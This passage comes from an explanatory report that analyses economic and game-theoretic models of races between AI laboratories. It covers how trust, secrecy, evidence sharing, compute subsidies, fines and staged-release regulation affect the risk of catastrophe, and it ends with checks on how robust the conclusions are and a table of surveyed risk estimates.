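No equilibrium in the same example ends before 1.91, which is where a firm would stop if its rival never got started. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it were always wrongly sure that its rival was about to stop. Firms in this race can therefore push the technology as far as someone with a persistent false belief would, although neither firm holds one.

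Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might face a rival that never stops. A firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being rational. In the previous section's example, a firm that believed the hazard was below 0.5 would also never stop. So trust can also be interpreted as a firm's confidence that its rival recognises the danger, and under that interpretation the model covers firms that are unsure of each other's beliefs about the hazard.

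In that example, with a hazard of 1, each firm can expect 10 times its current profit flow if both stop now. If both race forever, each can expect 1.18 times its current flow. If only one ever stops, the firm that stops can expect 0.74 times its current flow. News that a firm has stopped reaches its rival after a random delay.

With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational. With intermediate trust, two rational firms can both stop immediately in equilibrium, because each expects the other to stop at the same moment. But they can also both race forever in equilibrium, because neither would stop first.

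When trust is high, a firm would be willing to stop first and let its rival find out later, so endless racing becomes unlikely. The probability that two rational firms race forever is then at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds for high trust to the firms' actual odds that a rival is rational. If the average delay is 2 and trust is 50%, this probability is at most 4.4%.

Faster news does not help at every level of trust. The next table shows the thresholds and what happens if trust is 8%.

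| Average delay | Trust is low below | Trust is high above | Outcome if trust is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% | Stopping and racing are both equilibria |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% | Every equilibrium ends in disaster |
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | Every equilibrium ends in disaster |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | Two rational firms race for ever with a probability of at most 42% |

Suppose the firms plan to stop together now. A firm that follows the plan expects 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × 0.74 = 1.48 times its current profit flow. It could instead keep racing until it learns that its rival has stopped, so that it is not left behind if the rival never does. With an average delay of 4 in learning this, waiting is worth 1.41, so the firm follows the plan. With an average delay of 2, waiting is shorter and safer and is worth 1.52, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops.

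Much faster news also solves the problem, without firms needing a plan to stop together. With a delay of 0.1, a firm that stops first expects 1.39 even if its rival races until it hears the news, compared with 1.18 from endless racing. A regulator would therefore make things better by speeding up monitoring a lot, but could make them worse by speeding it up only a little.

The trust thresholds are low in this example because the hazard is so high that stopping is worth far more than racing. If the hazard were 0.6 and the average delay 2, every equilibrium would end in disaster unless trust exceeded 38%.

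### Keeping pace when progress is secret

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can't start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, lets firms slow down and speed up at will. In the previous section's example, racing was the only equilibrium if the hazard beyond the safety threshold was below 0.5, and keeping pace with safety was the only equilibrium if that hazard was above 1.

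The two cutoffs come from the growth that firms give up by slowing to the pace of safety research. If both slow down, each loses growth from its own technology but avoids harm from its rival's. In the example, these effects are 2 and 1 per unit of technology, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, so the net loss of growth is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is better for both firms. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses 0.5 × 2 = 1, so a hazard above 1 is enough to make it slow down briefly even on its own. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm gives up less growth by keeping pace with it. If safety advanced at 0.8 of the maximum speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

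Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose that a firm deploys each new technology after a fixed lag, and that only then does the technology earn profits, create danger and become visible to the firm's rival. Firms might sustain restraint if each keeps to an agreed pace until it sees that the other has not, and then races permanently. But during the lag, a cheating firm can build a lead that its rival can never close. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives the condition for the longest lag at which neither firm gains by cheating. With a discount rate of 3, the condition works out as follows.

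| Hazard beyond the threshold | Longest lag at which both firms keep pace |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The model assumes that the firms agree on the hazard. If they don't, each decides whether to cheat according to its own belief. Suppose firm 1 believes the hazard is 0.75, firm 2 believes it is 0.6, each knows the other's view, and both follow the same strategy as before. Firm 2 will then cheat if the lag is longer than 0.09, while firm 1 would cheat only if it were longer than 0.27. The firm that is less worried about the danger therefore determines how long a lag the arrangement can survive. As a possible remedy, the paper mentions having outside evaluators work inside the firms, which could shorten the lag. This would help firm 2 keep its word even if its belief about the hazard didn't change.

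### Sharing evidence with a rival

Firms that disagree could also try to convince each other. Bonomi studies this in teams. Suppose Ann believes effort on a project can produce a breakthrough, and her partner Bob thinks it is a waste of time. If Ann succeeds, Bob will change his mind and work harder in the next period. In one case of the model, Ann would put in an effort of 0.4 if she cared only about her own results. If a breakthrough by Bob is worth half as much to her as one of her own, she puts in 0.48 in the first period, because she also wants to convince him.

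In a race, this motive disappears or reverses. If a breakthrough by Bob would lower Ann's payoff by half as much as one of her own would raise it, then by the same formula she would reduce her first-period effort to 0.32, because a success would show Bob that the project is promising. A firm in a race may therefore want to hide good news about the technology and spread bad news, which might persuade its rivals to slow down.

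Rivals who understand this will be suspicious of bad news. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026), each of two AI laboratories has a private system for detecting dangers, and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because they are afraid of losing their place in the race, the laboratories can get stuck requiring too high a level of risk before they act, so that even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. A laboratory can also destroy trust in the evidence it shares by disclosing evidence selectively to make a danger look worse.

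Selective disclosure can make a reported alarm much weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory's new system is seriously dangerous. A test raises an alarm 90% of the time if the system is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is harmless. If the laboratory runs one test and reports an alarm, the rival should raise its estimate to 69%. But suppose the rival suspects that the laboratory ran five independent tests, and would report one alarm if any occurred but hide the other results. Five tests on a harmless system produce at least one alarm 41% of the time, so the rival should raise its estimate only to 38%.

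If the rival repeats the test and gets an alarm, its estimate rises to 85%. The early-warning paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. This condition is demanding because the rivals who most need a warning may lack the means to check it.

Verification removes doubt about the evidence, but firms can still disagree about how likely the danger was beforehand. A rival that thinks there is only a 2% chance of serious danger will raise its estimate to 16% after a single alarm that it trusts completely. Both firms multiply their odds by the same factor, as they do when a project keeps failing, so they need a lot of evidence before their estimates come close. Firms that disagree about a danger might therefore do better to agree in advance on what each will do if a particular test raises an alarm.

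A firm could reveal its capability instead of its warnings. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that this has two opposing effects on the risk of disaster, and the race model of Armstrong and colleagues illustrates this simply. In that model, the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Suppose two teams have capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

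If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team gives up all safety to keep a chance of winning, and the stronger team can set its safety level equal to its lead without falling behind.

| Stronger team's capability | Weaker team's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
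|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 55% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 55% | 30% |

Openness makes a close race more dangerous, because the leader learns that it has no room for caution, and an uneven race safer, because the leader learns that it can slow down. In this example the two effects cancel out exactly, so the risk averaged over all possible capabilities is two thirds with or without openness. The effects need not cancel out in other models.

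The stronger team would welcome making capabilities public only if its rival were less than half as capable as itself, since only then would it win with more safety than before. But it can't know this until the capabilities are public. A team with a capability of 0.9 thinks there is a 45% chance that its rival's is below 0.45, because the two are independent. A team that wrongly believed it was far ahead would be more eager to make capabilities public, and in a close race it would then discover its mistake when that knowledge makes the race most dangerous.

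## Deciding whom to subsidise or regulate when firms disagree

A government or charitable funder that wants a safer race can also change the prices firms pay. Cloud providers already sell compute to some AI developers more cheaply than to others, and a funder could do the same with a subsidy. Jensen and colleagues found that when firms disagree about how hard safety is, subsidising the firm that thinks it is hard works if the disagreement is large enough, but can backfire if it is moderate.

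### Half-price compute in the running example

In the running example, where firm 1 has accurate beliefs and firm 2 believes A is 40, true aggregate safety is 0.743 when both firms pay 0.2 for compute. Suppose a funder halves firm 1's compute price to 0.1.

Each firm's believed safety is still 1 − √(r/(Aq)), but with its own price for r. The condition for the chances of winning becomes

q₁/q₂ = (σ₁/r₁)/(σ₂/r₂)

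so if two firms are equally confident in their own technology, the one that pays half as much wins twice as often. The solution is q₁ = 2/3. To check, firm 1's believed safety is 1 − √(0.1/6.67) = 0.878 and firm 2's is 1 − √(0.2/13.3) = 0.878, so the two are equal and firm 1 is exactly twice as likely to win.

Firm 2 now buys only 0.179 units of safety compute. At the true A, its technology is therefore safe with probability 64.2%, and true aggregate safety is 2/3 × 0.878 + 1/3 × 0.642 = 0.799. The table compares this with the alternatives and gives the funder's bill in units of the prize.

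| | No subsidy | Half price for firm 1 (accurate) | Half price for firm 2 (optimistic) | Half price for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's chance of winning | 46.8% | 66.7% | 28.0% | 47.9% |
| True safety of firm 1's technology | 79.3% | 87.8% | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| True safety of firm 2's technology | 70.0% | 64.2% | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| True aggregate safety | 0.743 | 0.799 | 0.781 | 0.811 |
| Funder's bill | 0 | 0.267 | 0.230 | 0.539 |

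Subsidising firm 1, the accurate firm, is safer than subsidising the optimist. It also costs more, because firm 1 buys more compute at the lower price. But the extra spending doesn't explain the higher safety, since a 45% discount for firm 1 would cost only 0.223 and still give a safety of 0.791.

Whichever firm gets the discount, its rival becomes less safe. Jensen and colleagues attribute this to the rival cutting corners on safety to stay competitive. In the running example, the rival instead becomes less safe because it is less likely to win and so has less to protect. It doesn't race harder. When firm 1 gets the discount, firm 2 cuts its performance spending by 13% and its safety spending by 23%.

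The discount can also push the rival out. When firm 2 pays half price, firm 1 expects a payoff of only 0.003. If firm 2's discount were 55%, firm 1 would expect a loss and prefer to leave. Firm 2 is less likely to leave when firm 1 pays half price, but only because it overestimates its payoff, expecting 0.062 when the true value is −0.017.

Helping firm 1 is still safer when firm 2 is only slightly optimistic, but the margin is tiny. If firm 2 believes A is 12, true aggregate safety is 0.835 when firm 1 is helped and 0.833 when firm 2 is helped. If it believes A is 15, the figures are 0.829 and 0.825. A modeller has to change other parameters to find a case where helping the optimist is safer.

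### When helping the optimist is safer

Jensen and colleagues plot the difference in safety between subsidising the optimist and subsidising the accurate firm as the optimist's belief rises from the true value of 10. When the belief is moderately too high, subsidising the optimist is safer for some strengths of the trade-off between performance and safety (θ). When the belief is far too high, subsidising the accurate firm is safer for every θ they plot. Their Claim 4 states that this holds for all other parameter values as long as only the winner can cause a disaster. They solved the model at a range of test points and found no exception, but they did not prove the claim.

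A variant of the running example shows the reversal. Let θ be 1, so that doubling performance halves the odds of a safe outcome for the same safety spending, and let the true A be 1. The other parameters stay the same. The two budget conditions then simplify to one equation for each firm and one that links them:

σᵢ(σᵢ − qᵢ) = Aᵢ(1 − σᵢ)²

(1 − σ₁)/(1 − σ₂) = √(A₂r₁/(A₁r₂))

Only the ratio of the two prices matters. Each firm believes its payoff is q²σ, so neither wants to leave. The table gives true aggregate safety.

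| Firm 2's believed A (true value 1) | No subsidy | Half price for firm 1 (accurate) | Half price for firm 2 (optimistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.636 | 0.652 | 0.660 |
| 4 | 0.551 | 0.565 | 0.582 |
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.484 | 0.494 |
| 40 | 0.340 | 0.375 | 0.354 |

Helping the optimist is safer until its belief is somewhere between 10 and 20 times the true value.

When firm 2 believes A is 4, subsidising firm 1 lowers the true safety of firm 2's technology from 51% to 45%, and firm 2 still wins 49% of the time. Subsidising firm 2 instead raises the safety of its technology to 59%, while firm 1, which knows how dangerous the technology is, reduces its own safety only from 62% to 57%. When firm 2 believes A is 40, subsidising it still makes its technology safer, but only to 32%, and firm 2 then wins 84% of the time.

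A subsidy raises safety in every row, but Jensen and colleagues report that subsidising a firm that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often makes the race less safe than having no subsidy. A large enough subsidy to either firm can bring safety as close to certainty as the funder likes, because the rival can then hardly compete and the subsidised firm can spend its cheap compute on safety. This result assumes a fixed prize. If a firm also valued performance for its own sake, it would keep spending on performance after its rival had fallen behind.

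Claim 4 fails under independent risks. Suppose the accurate firm's technology is 80% safe and the optimist's is 20% safe. Under winner-only risk, raising the accurate firm's chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3 raises aggregate safety from 50% to 60%. Under independent risks, aggregate safety is 80% × 20% = 16% whoever wins, because the optimist's technology poses the same risk even if that firm loses. A funder may therefore do better by getting the optimist to make its technology safer.

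### Firms that disagree about the cost of a disaster

A firm may also count as safety-conscious because its d, the cost of a disaster, is high. In their appendix on this case, Jensen and colleagues set one firm's d at twice its rival's and find that helping the less worried firm is often safer.

Under independent risks with θ = 0, this result can be checked by hand. Each firm's chance of winning then depends only on the prices, so it is 1/2 if both pay the same and 2/3 for a firm that pays half as much as its rival. Each firm's safety is

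σᵢ = 1 − √(rᵢ/(A(qᵢ + dᵢ)σⱼ))

where σᵢ and σⱼ are the probabilities that firm i and its rival cause no disaster. Suppose both firms know that A is 10, firm 1 has d = 1, and firm 2 has d = 0.5. The usual price is 0.02, because at 0.2 the firms might rather leave.

| | Safety of firm 1 (more worried) | Safety of firm 2 (less worried) | Aggregate safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.919 |
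| Half price for firm 1 | 97.5% | 95.0% | 0.927 |
| Half price for firm 2 | 96.1% | 97.0% | 0.932 |

The worried firm has a reason to be careful even if it expects to lose, because a disaster would still reduce its payoff by 1. It therefore hardly lowers its safety when its rival gets the subsidy. The less worried firm's caution depends more on its chance of winning, so its safety responds more to a subsidy and to losing ground.

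The general pattern in the appendix is more complicated. Under independent risks, helping the less worried firm is safer when θ is low, but at higher θ it depends on several other parameters. Under winner-only risk, helping the more worried firm can also be safer when θ is near zero, if safety scales poorly with compute and performance scales well. A funder who hears that a laboratory "takes safety seriously" therefore has to find out whether the laboratory thinks safety is hard to achieve or disasters are very damaging, because the two beliefs can have opposite implications for which firm to subsidise.

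### Paying for safety instead of compute

A discount on all compute mostly subsidises performance, because firms use most of their compute for it. If the funder in the running example halves the price of safety compute only, for both firms, the chances of winning and the safety levels are the same as when both firms pay half price for everything. This is because equal discounts on performance compute cancel out. True aggregate safety is again 0.811, but the subsidy bill falls from 0.539 to 0.093. The funder also doesn't need to know which firm is the optimist.

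The funder does need to know how firms use the compute, because the same chips can serve both safety and performance. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen and colleagues assume that the funder can set a price but can't control how a firm divides what it buys. They suggest that discounts for firms that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than changing prices alone.

A regulator could also use an audit to enforce a minimum standard without a subsidy. If the regulator in the running example requires every firm's technology to be at least 80% safe, each firm must buy 0.4 units of safety compute. Firm 2 thinks this makes its technology 94% safe and considers the rule excessive, but it complies and still expects a payoff of 0.195. True aggregate safety is 0.800, the same as if both firms knew the truth, and firm 2's true payoff rises from 0.101 to 0.119. Firm 1's true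 payoff falls from 0.097 to 0.089 because firm 2 is even more confident in its technology and races slightly harder.

The standard has to be based on measured safety. If the regulator asked each firm to certify its own safety, firm 2 would honestly report 80% after buying 0.1 units, although its technology would really be 50% safe.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares similar options in a model of a company that supplies a language model to other firms. Audits and fines raise safety investment without public money, but they cut profits and might slow adoption. Subsidies raise investment and profits, but they need funding. The firms in that model are all alike, so the model can't show how a fine affects firms that disagree about the chance of paying it.

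### Why a fine for harm misfires

Economists usually recommend that whoever causes harm should pay for it. Suppose a winner whose technology causes a disaster must pay a fine equal to the prize of 1. If both firms in the running example knew that A is 10, the fine would raise aggregate safety from 0.800 to 0.859. When firm 2 believes A is 40, the fine raises true aggregate safety from 0.743 to only 0.809. Firm 2 expects to be fined after 7% of its wins, but the true figure is 22%, so the fine has the least effect on the firm whose behaviour most needs to change.

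In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study this problem with a single developer, who may be more optimistic than the regulator about the harm an algorithm would do to the public. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone at once or test it first on a limited number of users. After the test, the developer can withdraw it in a second period.

For example, suppose 1,000 households would each pay 1 per period to use an algorithm. If it is harmful, each user causes damage worth 10 to other people. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that it is harmful, and the developer thinks 5%. Under the regulator's belief, each user causes expected damage of 2 for a benefit of 1, so immediate release is a mistake.

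A tax equal to the actual damage would give the right incentive to a developer who shared the regulator's belief. But the optimistic developer expects to pay only 0.5 per user, so it releases the algorithm to everyone. If the law also caps the tax at the developer's revenue, as limited liability might, a developer who shares the regulator's belief expects to pay only 0.2 per user and releases it too.

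The regulator could instead charge 2 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. No developer would then release the algorithm to everyone immediately, whatever it believed. But the charge doesn't produce a test of the right size. Suppose that the chance that a test on m households reveals the truth is √(m/1000), and that the two periods count equally. Each household in the test costs society 1 on balance. A successful test lets the regulator approve a harmless algorithm, which it thinks is worth 0.8 × 1000. The best m therefore makes

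800 × √(m/1000) − m

as large as possible, and it is 160. The optimistic developer pays the same net cost of 1 per household but thinks a successful test is worth 950, so it tests on 226 households. A developer who is certain that the algorithm is harmless tests on 250.

If the regulator knew the developer's belief, it could adjust the charge. For a developer who thinks the chance of harm is 5%, a charge of about 2.19 would bring the test down to 160 households. But the same charge would make a developer who shared the regulator's belief test on only 113 households. The regulator can't rely on asking developers what they believe, because they could lower their charge by claiming to be pessimistic.

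### Testing first, then deciding

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. In the first stage, the regulator allows full release if it thinks the expected harm is low enough, and otherwise limits the number of users in a test. In the second, it uses the test results to approve the algorithm or order its withdrawal. In the example, the regulator limits the test to 160 households. It then approves release to all 1,000 if the algorithm proves harmless, and to none if it proves harmful or the test reveals nothing.

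Guerreiro and colleagues assume that no developer is more pessimistic than the regulator. Every developer therefore wants to sell to at least 160 households, and the limit holds them all to that number, so the regulator doesn't need to know the developer's belief. A tax could produce the same result only if it took away everything a developer earned by departing from the limit, and such a tax would effectively be a limit.

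The assumption about optimism matters because a developer that was more pessimistic than the regulator, and would itself suffer from the harm, might test on fewer people than the regulator wanted. An upper limit would not prevent that.

The policy is also optimal only under the regulator's own belief, which Guerreiro and colleagues use to measure welfare. If the developer is right that the chance of harm is 5%, immediate release would bring a net benefit of 0.5 per user, and the limit delays most of it. Brunnermeier and colleagues require an improvement under every reasonable belief, and by that test neither the limit nor immediate release would beat the other in this example.

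Testing helps only if a release can be undone. If it can't, the best policy in the model is to permit only the algorithms whose expected benefits, by the regulator's estimate, exceed their expected harms. A catastrophe that ends the race can't be undone, so a regulator would have to rely on tests that give warning without causing the disaster.

Guerreiro and colleagues see a resemblance between their policy and the European Union's approach, which bans some high-risk uses of AI and provides supervised trials before full release. They contrast this with the United States, which has relied more on liability after the fact. They argue that liability works well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and the two hardly disagree. In their model, developers also sometimes choose limited releases for their own reasons. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted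 release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example.

The model has only one developer, so a delay for testing never lets a rival get ahead, but in a race the regulator would need to hold every serious competitor to the same rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much this matters in an illustrative race between three AI laboratories. When one laboratory alone slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow only part of the way. Making every laboratory spend a quarter of its compute on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, whereas a common limit on the share of compute spent on capability research lowers it to 4%. The paper therefore argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, probably won't slow the race, because it provides for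 safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

### How many firms share the resources

Whether extra resources make firms safer may depend on how many firms are racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed, and the risk rises.

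Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but its effect on risk reverses at a critical number of firms. Below that number, firms expect to gain from reaching the technology. Above it, they race even though reaching it has a negative expected value, because, as in Tan's model, a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part. According to an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then spend more on both safety and speed. The researchers suggest that policymakers might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

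Jensen and colleagues find a different condition for identical firms. In their model, cheaper compute for everyone makes the race safer if θ is below α/β, meaning that safety improves when a firm scales up both kinds of spending together. This is partly why halving both firms' prices raised safety in the running example, where θ is zero. A funder would therefore want to know how safety scales with compute as well as how many firms are racing.

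To cover disagreement, the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would need a separate belief for each firm about how much safety its resources produce, and an assumption about what each firm knows of the others' beliefs. The critical number of firms depends on whether the technology has a positive expected value, so firms that disagree about the danger could arrive at different numbers. Suppose that reaching the technology is worth 1 if all goes well and −1 if it ends in disaster. A firm that puts the chance of disaster at 30% expects a gain of 0.4, and one that puts it at 60% expects a loss of 0.2. The two would then place the same race on opposite sides of the threshold, and a grant might lead one to spend more on safety and the other to take more risk. A funder who relied on the optimist's estimate could think that the race was small enough for extra resources to help when they would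 make it more dangerous.

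## Testing whether a conclusion holds

In the running example, halving the accurate firm's compute price gave a safer race than halving the optimist's, with a true aggregate safety of 0.799 against 0.781. A gap this small could easily depend on a single assumption, so a funder should know which assumptions it depends on before paying for anything. Five checks find most problems. The first only requires new arithmetic on the existing budgets, while the others require solving the model again.

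### The five checks

Start with the true value of A, leaving the firms' beliefs at 10 and 40 so that their budgets stay the same.

| True A | Safety if firm 1 (believes 10) pays half price | Safety if firm 2 (believes 40) pays half price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.329 | 0.266 |
| 10 | 0.799 | 0.781 |
| 40 | 0.937 | 0.934 |

The ranking holds even if firm 2 turns out to be right, though by then the choice hardly matters.

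The next test changes each firm's belief separately. Lowering firm 2's belief from 40 to 12 nearly eliminated the margin. Changing firm 1's belief can leave the race with no pure-strategy equilibrium. If firm 1 believes A is 5 and firm 2 gets the discount, a solver returns an aggregate safety of 0.790, but that value doesn't correspond to an equilibrium of this kind, because firm 1 expects a payoff of −0.024 and would rather leave the race. Code that uses one variable for both the true A and firm 1's belief can't run this check, because changing the variable changes both.

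The second check is to change what the firms know about each other. If each firm wrongly assumes that its rival shares its belief, safety is 0.797 when firm 1 gets the discount and 0.780 when firm 2 does, so giving it to firm 1 is still safer. In Tan's deployment race, this change affected the result. When each firm thought itself the safer one, they deployed at a prize of 20 if they were unaware of the disagreement and at 6.25 if they knew of it.

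Third, switch the risk assumption, so that either firm can cause a disaster and not only the winner. At the usual compute price of 0.2, firm 1 would again rather leave if firm 2 got the discount. At a tenth of that price both firms stay, and the ranking reverses. (Each firm applies its own believed A to both technologies.)

| Who can cause a disaster | Safety if firm 1 pays half price | Safety if firm 2 pays half price |
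|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| Either firm | 0.829 | 0.850 |

As before, making the optimist lose more often reduces the risk only if the loser is harmless.

The fourth test changes the functional form by raising each firm's performance to a power before taking shares. A lower power makes spending matter less to who wins. With a power of 1, as in the running example, helping firm 1 is better than helping firm 2 by 0.018. With a power of one half the lead falls to 0.005, and with one quarter helping firm 2 is better by 0.001. Helping the careful firm works mainly by making it win more often, and a discount can hardly do that when spending barely affects the result.

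The last check is to look for other equilibria and discard the false solutions described earlier. A conclusion fails if it is true in one equilibrium and false in another. In Polborn's game, for example, correcting the optimist's belief makes the race safer if the firms always settle on the safest equilibrium, but it may change nothing if they have settled on a less safe one.

### Passing at many points is not proof

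Each check above changed one thing and tried a few values. Jensen and colleagues tested more systematically, because their model is too complicated to prove much about with algebra. They start with a hypothesis, such as "whenever the parameters lie in this set, subsidising the safety-conscious firm is better". They then solve for the equilibrium at a finite number of test points from the set, and accept the hypothesis as a claim if it holds at all of them. They describe the accepted claims as robust observations about the model's behaviour, not as mathematical results.

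The variant of the running example with θ = 1 shows the difference between the two. If a grid stopped where the optimist believes A is 10 times its true value, its results would support the claim that helping the optimist is always safer. That claim is false when the optimist believes A is 40 times its true value.

The number of races to solve grows quickly as the grid gets finer. With two firms that differ only in their belief about A, the model has eight numbers to vary, which are the true A, the optimist's belief, B, α, β, θ, d and r. Trying five values of each means solving 390,625 races, and trying ten means solving 100 million. Random sampling needs far fewer. If a claim holds at 300 points drawn at random, the modeller can be about 95% confident that it fails in less than 1% of the space, though the real race might lie in the part where it fails. Jensen and colleagues instead chose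 their points by judgement, concentrating on the regions they thought most likely. That is sensible if their judgement is good, but the number of points then doesn't give a level of confidence.

Claim 4, that subsidising the firm with the lower belief is better once the beliefs are far enough apart, is hard to test with a grid. An exception at one pair of beliefs can't refute it, because those beliefs might not be far enough apart. Success at a very distant pair can't confirm it either, because the ranking could reverse again further out. The grid does show where the threshold lies at the points tried, which is useful to a funder who knows roughly how far apart the firms' beliefs are. A harder test is to have the computer search for the parameters that minimise the margin by which the claim holds, rather than rely on a grid point happening to be a failure.

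### Beliefs about beliefs

The second check compared firms that know each other's beliefs with firms that don't. Jensen and colleagues assume the extreme case, in which each firm knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 paper *The Electronic Mail Game* shows by example that stopping that chain at any point can change what rational players do.

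In this example, two firms each choose to race or pause. A firm that races gets 0. If the technology is dangerous, both firms gain 2 by pausing together, but a firm that pauses alone loses 3, so pausing is worthwhile only if a firm thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to pause. If the technology is harmless, pausing always leads to a loss. The two cases are equally likely, and only firm 1 learns which is true.

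If there is a danger, firm 1's computer automatically reports it to firm 2's computer. The computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. Each firm sees how many messages it received.

- Firm 1 races if there is no danger.
- If firm 2 receives nothing, there is a 91% chance that there is no danger, so it races.
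- If firm 1 knows of the danger but receives no confirmation, either its message or the confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 53%, and in that case firm 2 is racing. The chance that firm 2 pauses is therefore at most 47%, so firm 1 races.
- If firm 2 receives one message and nothing more, there is a 53% chance that its confirmation got lost, which leaves firm 1 in the position just described. So firm 2 races.

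The same reasoning applies after every further message. Even if both firms know of the danger, and each knows that the other knows, up to twenty levels deep, neither pauses. If the danger were common knowledge, pausing together would be an equilibrium. Making messages less likely to get lost doesn't help, because a sender that gets no reply still finds it slightly more likely that its own message was lost than that the reply was. Reducing the penalty for pausing alone does help. If the penalty were 1 instead of 3, a firm would need only a 33% chance that its rival would pause, and the argument would break down at the third step.

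Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that a real player who had seen seventeen messages would still hold back. But Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that the problem arises in games generally, provided that the players don't completely rule out any circumstances that would make one of their actions clearly best. If a player could justify an action by some chain of reasoning about what rational rivals might do, then a tiny change in the player's beliefs, perhaps only in beliefs about beliefs many levels up, can make that action the only justifiable one.

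High-order beliefs matter little where reasoning leaves each firm only one justifiable action. In the prize contest where firm 1 believes the prize is 1 and firm 2 believes it is 2, suppose that neither firm can spend less than 0.01. Firm 1 never has a reason to spend more than 0.25. Firm 2 can work that out, so it spends between 0.131 and 0.457. Firm 1 can work that out in turn, so it spends between 0.219 and 0.25. The same reasoning then narrows firm 2's range to between 0.443 and 0.457, and firm 1's to between 0.219 and 0.223. Four or five steps take the firms almost to the equilibrium efforts of 2/9 and 4/9, so their tenth-level beliefs hardly matter.

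Some races have several equilibria, as in Polborn's game and in the models where firms can either stop together or race forever. A modeller who picks one of them is relying on beliefs that nobody could measure. It is better to report them all, and to be most doubtful of any in which a firm would lose heavily if its rival deviated.

Unlike a private message, a public announcement lets everyone see that everyone else has seen it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. The statement did this among employees, who don't set their companies' budgets.

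### How much disagreement to test

Beliefs of 10 and 40 were convenient numbers. What AI developers and researchers have said about the risk of catastrophe gives some idea of a realistic range. The surveys in the table come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The individual estimates come from the second of these and from Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* and Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

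| Who | What they estimated | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI researchers in the same survey | An "extremely bad" outcome, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks | 38% gave at least 10% | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
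| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | A catastrophe caused by AI this century | More than four in ten gave at least 10% | Alliancy |
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts, November 2026 | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050 | Three gave 60–80%; others called the risk low or impossible to estimate | Omni |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
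| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI killing everyone within ten years | Above 10% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | The same | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | International Business Times |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction, with no date given | About 50% | Klainerman |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI, September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Reportedly 70% | Klainerman |

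Estimates outside this table vary even more widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) puts Roman Yampolskiy's P(doom) at 99% and Yann LeCun's at effectively zero.

These numbers are estimates of how the whole race will end, not believed values of A. They depend on the speaker's belief about A and on how much the speaker expects the firms to spend on safety. In the running example, firm 1 puts the chance of disaster at 26% and firm 2 puts it at 8%. If both firms doubled their safety budgets, both estimates would fall, even if neither firm changed its belief about A.

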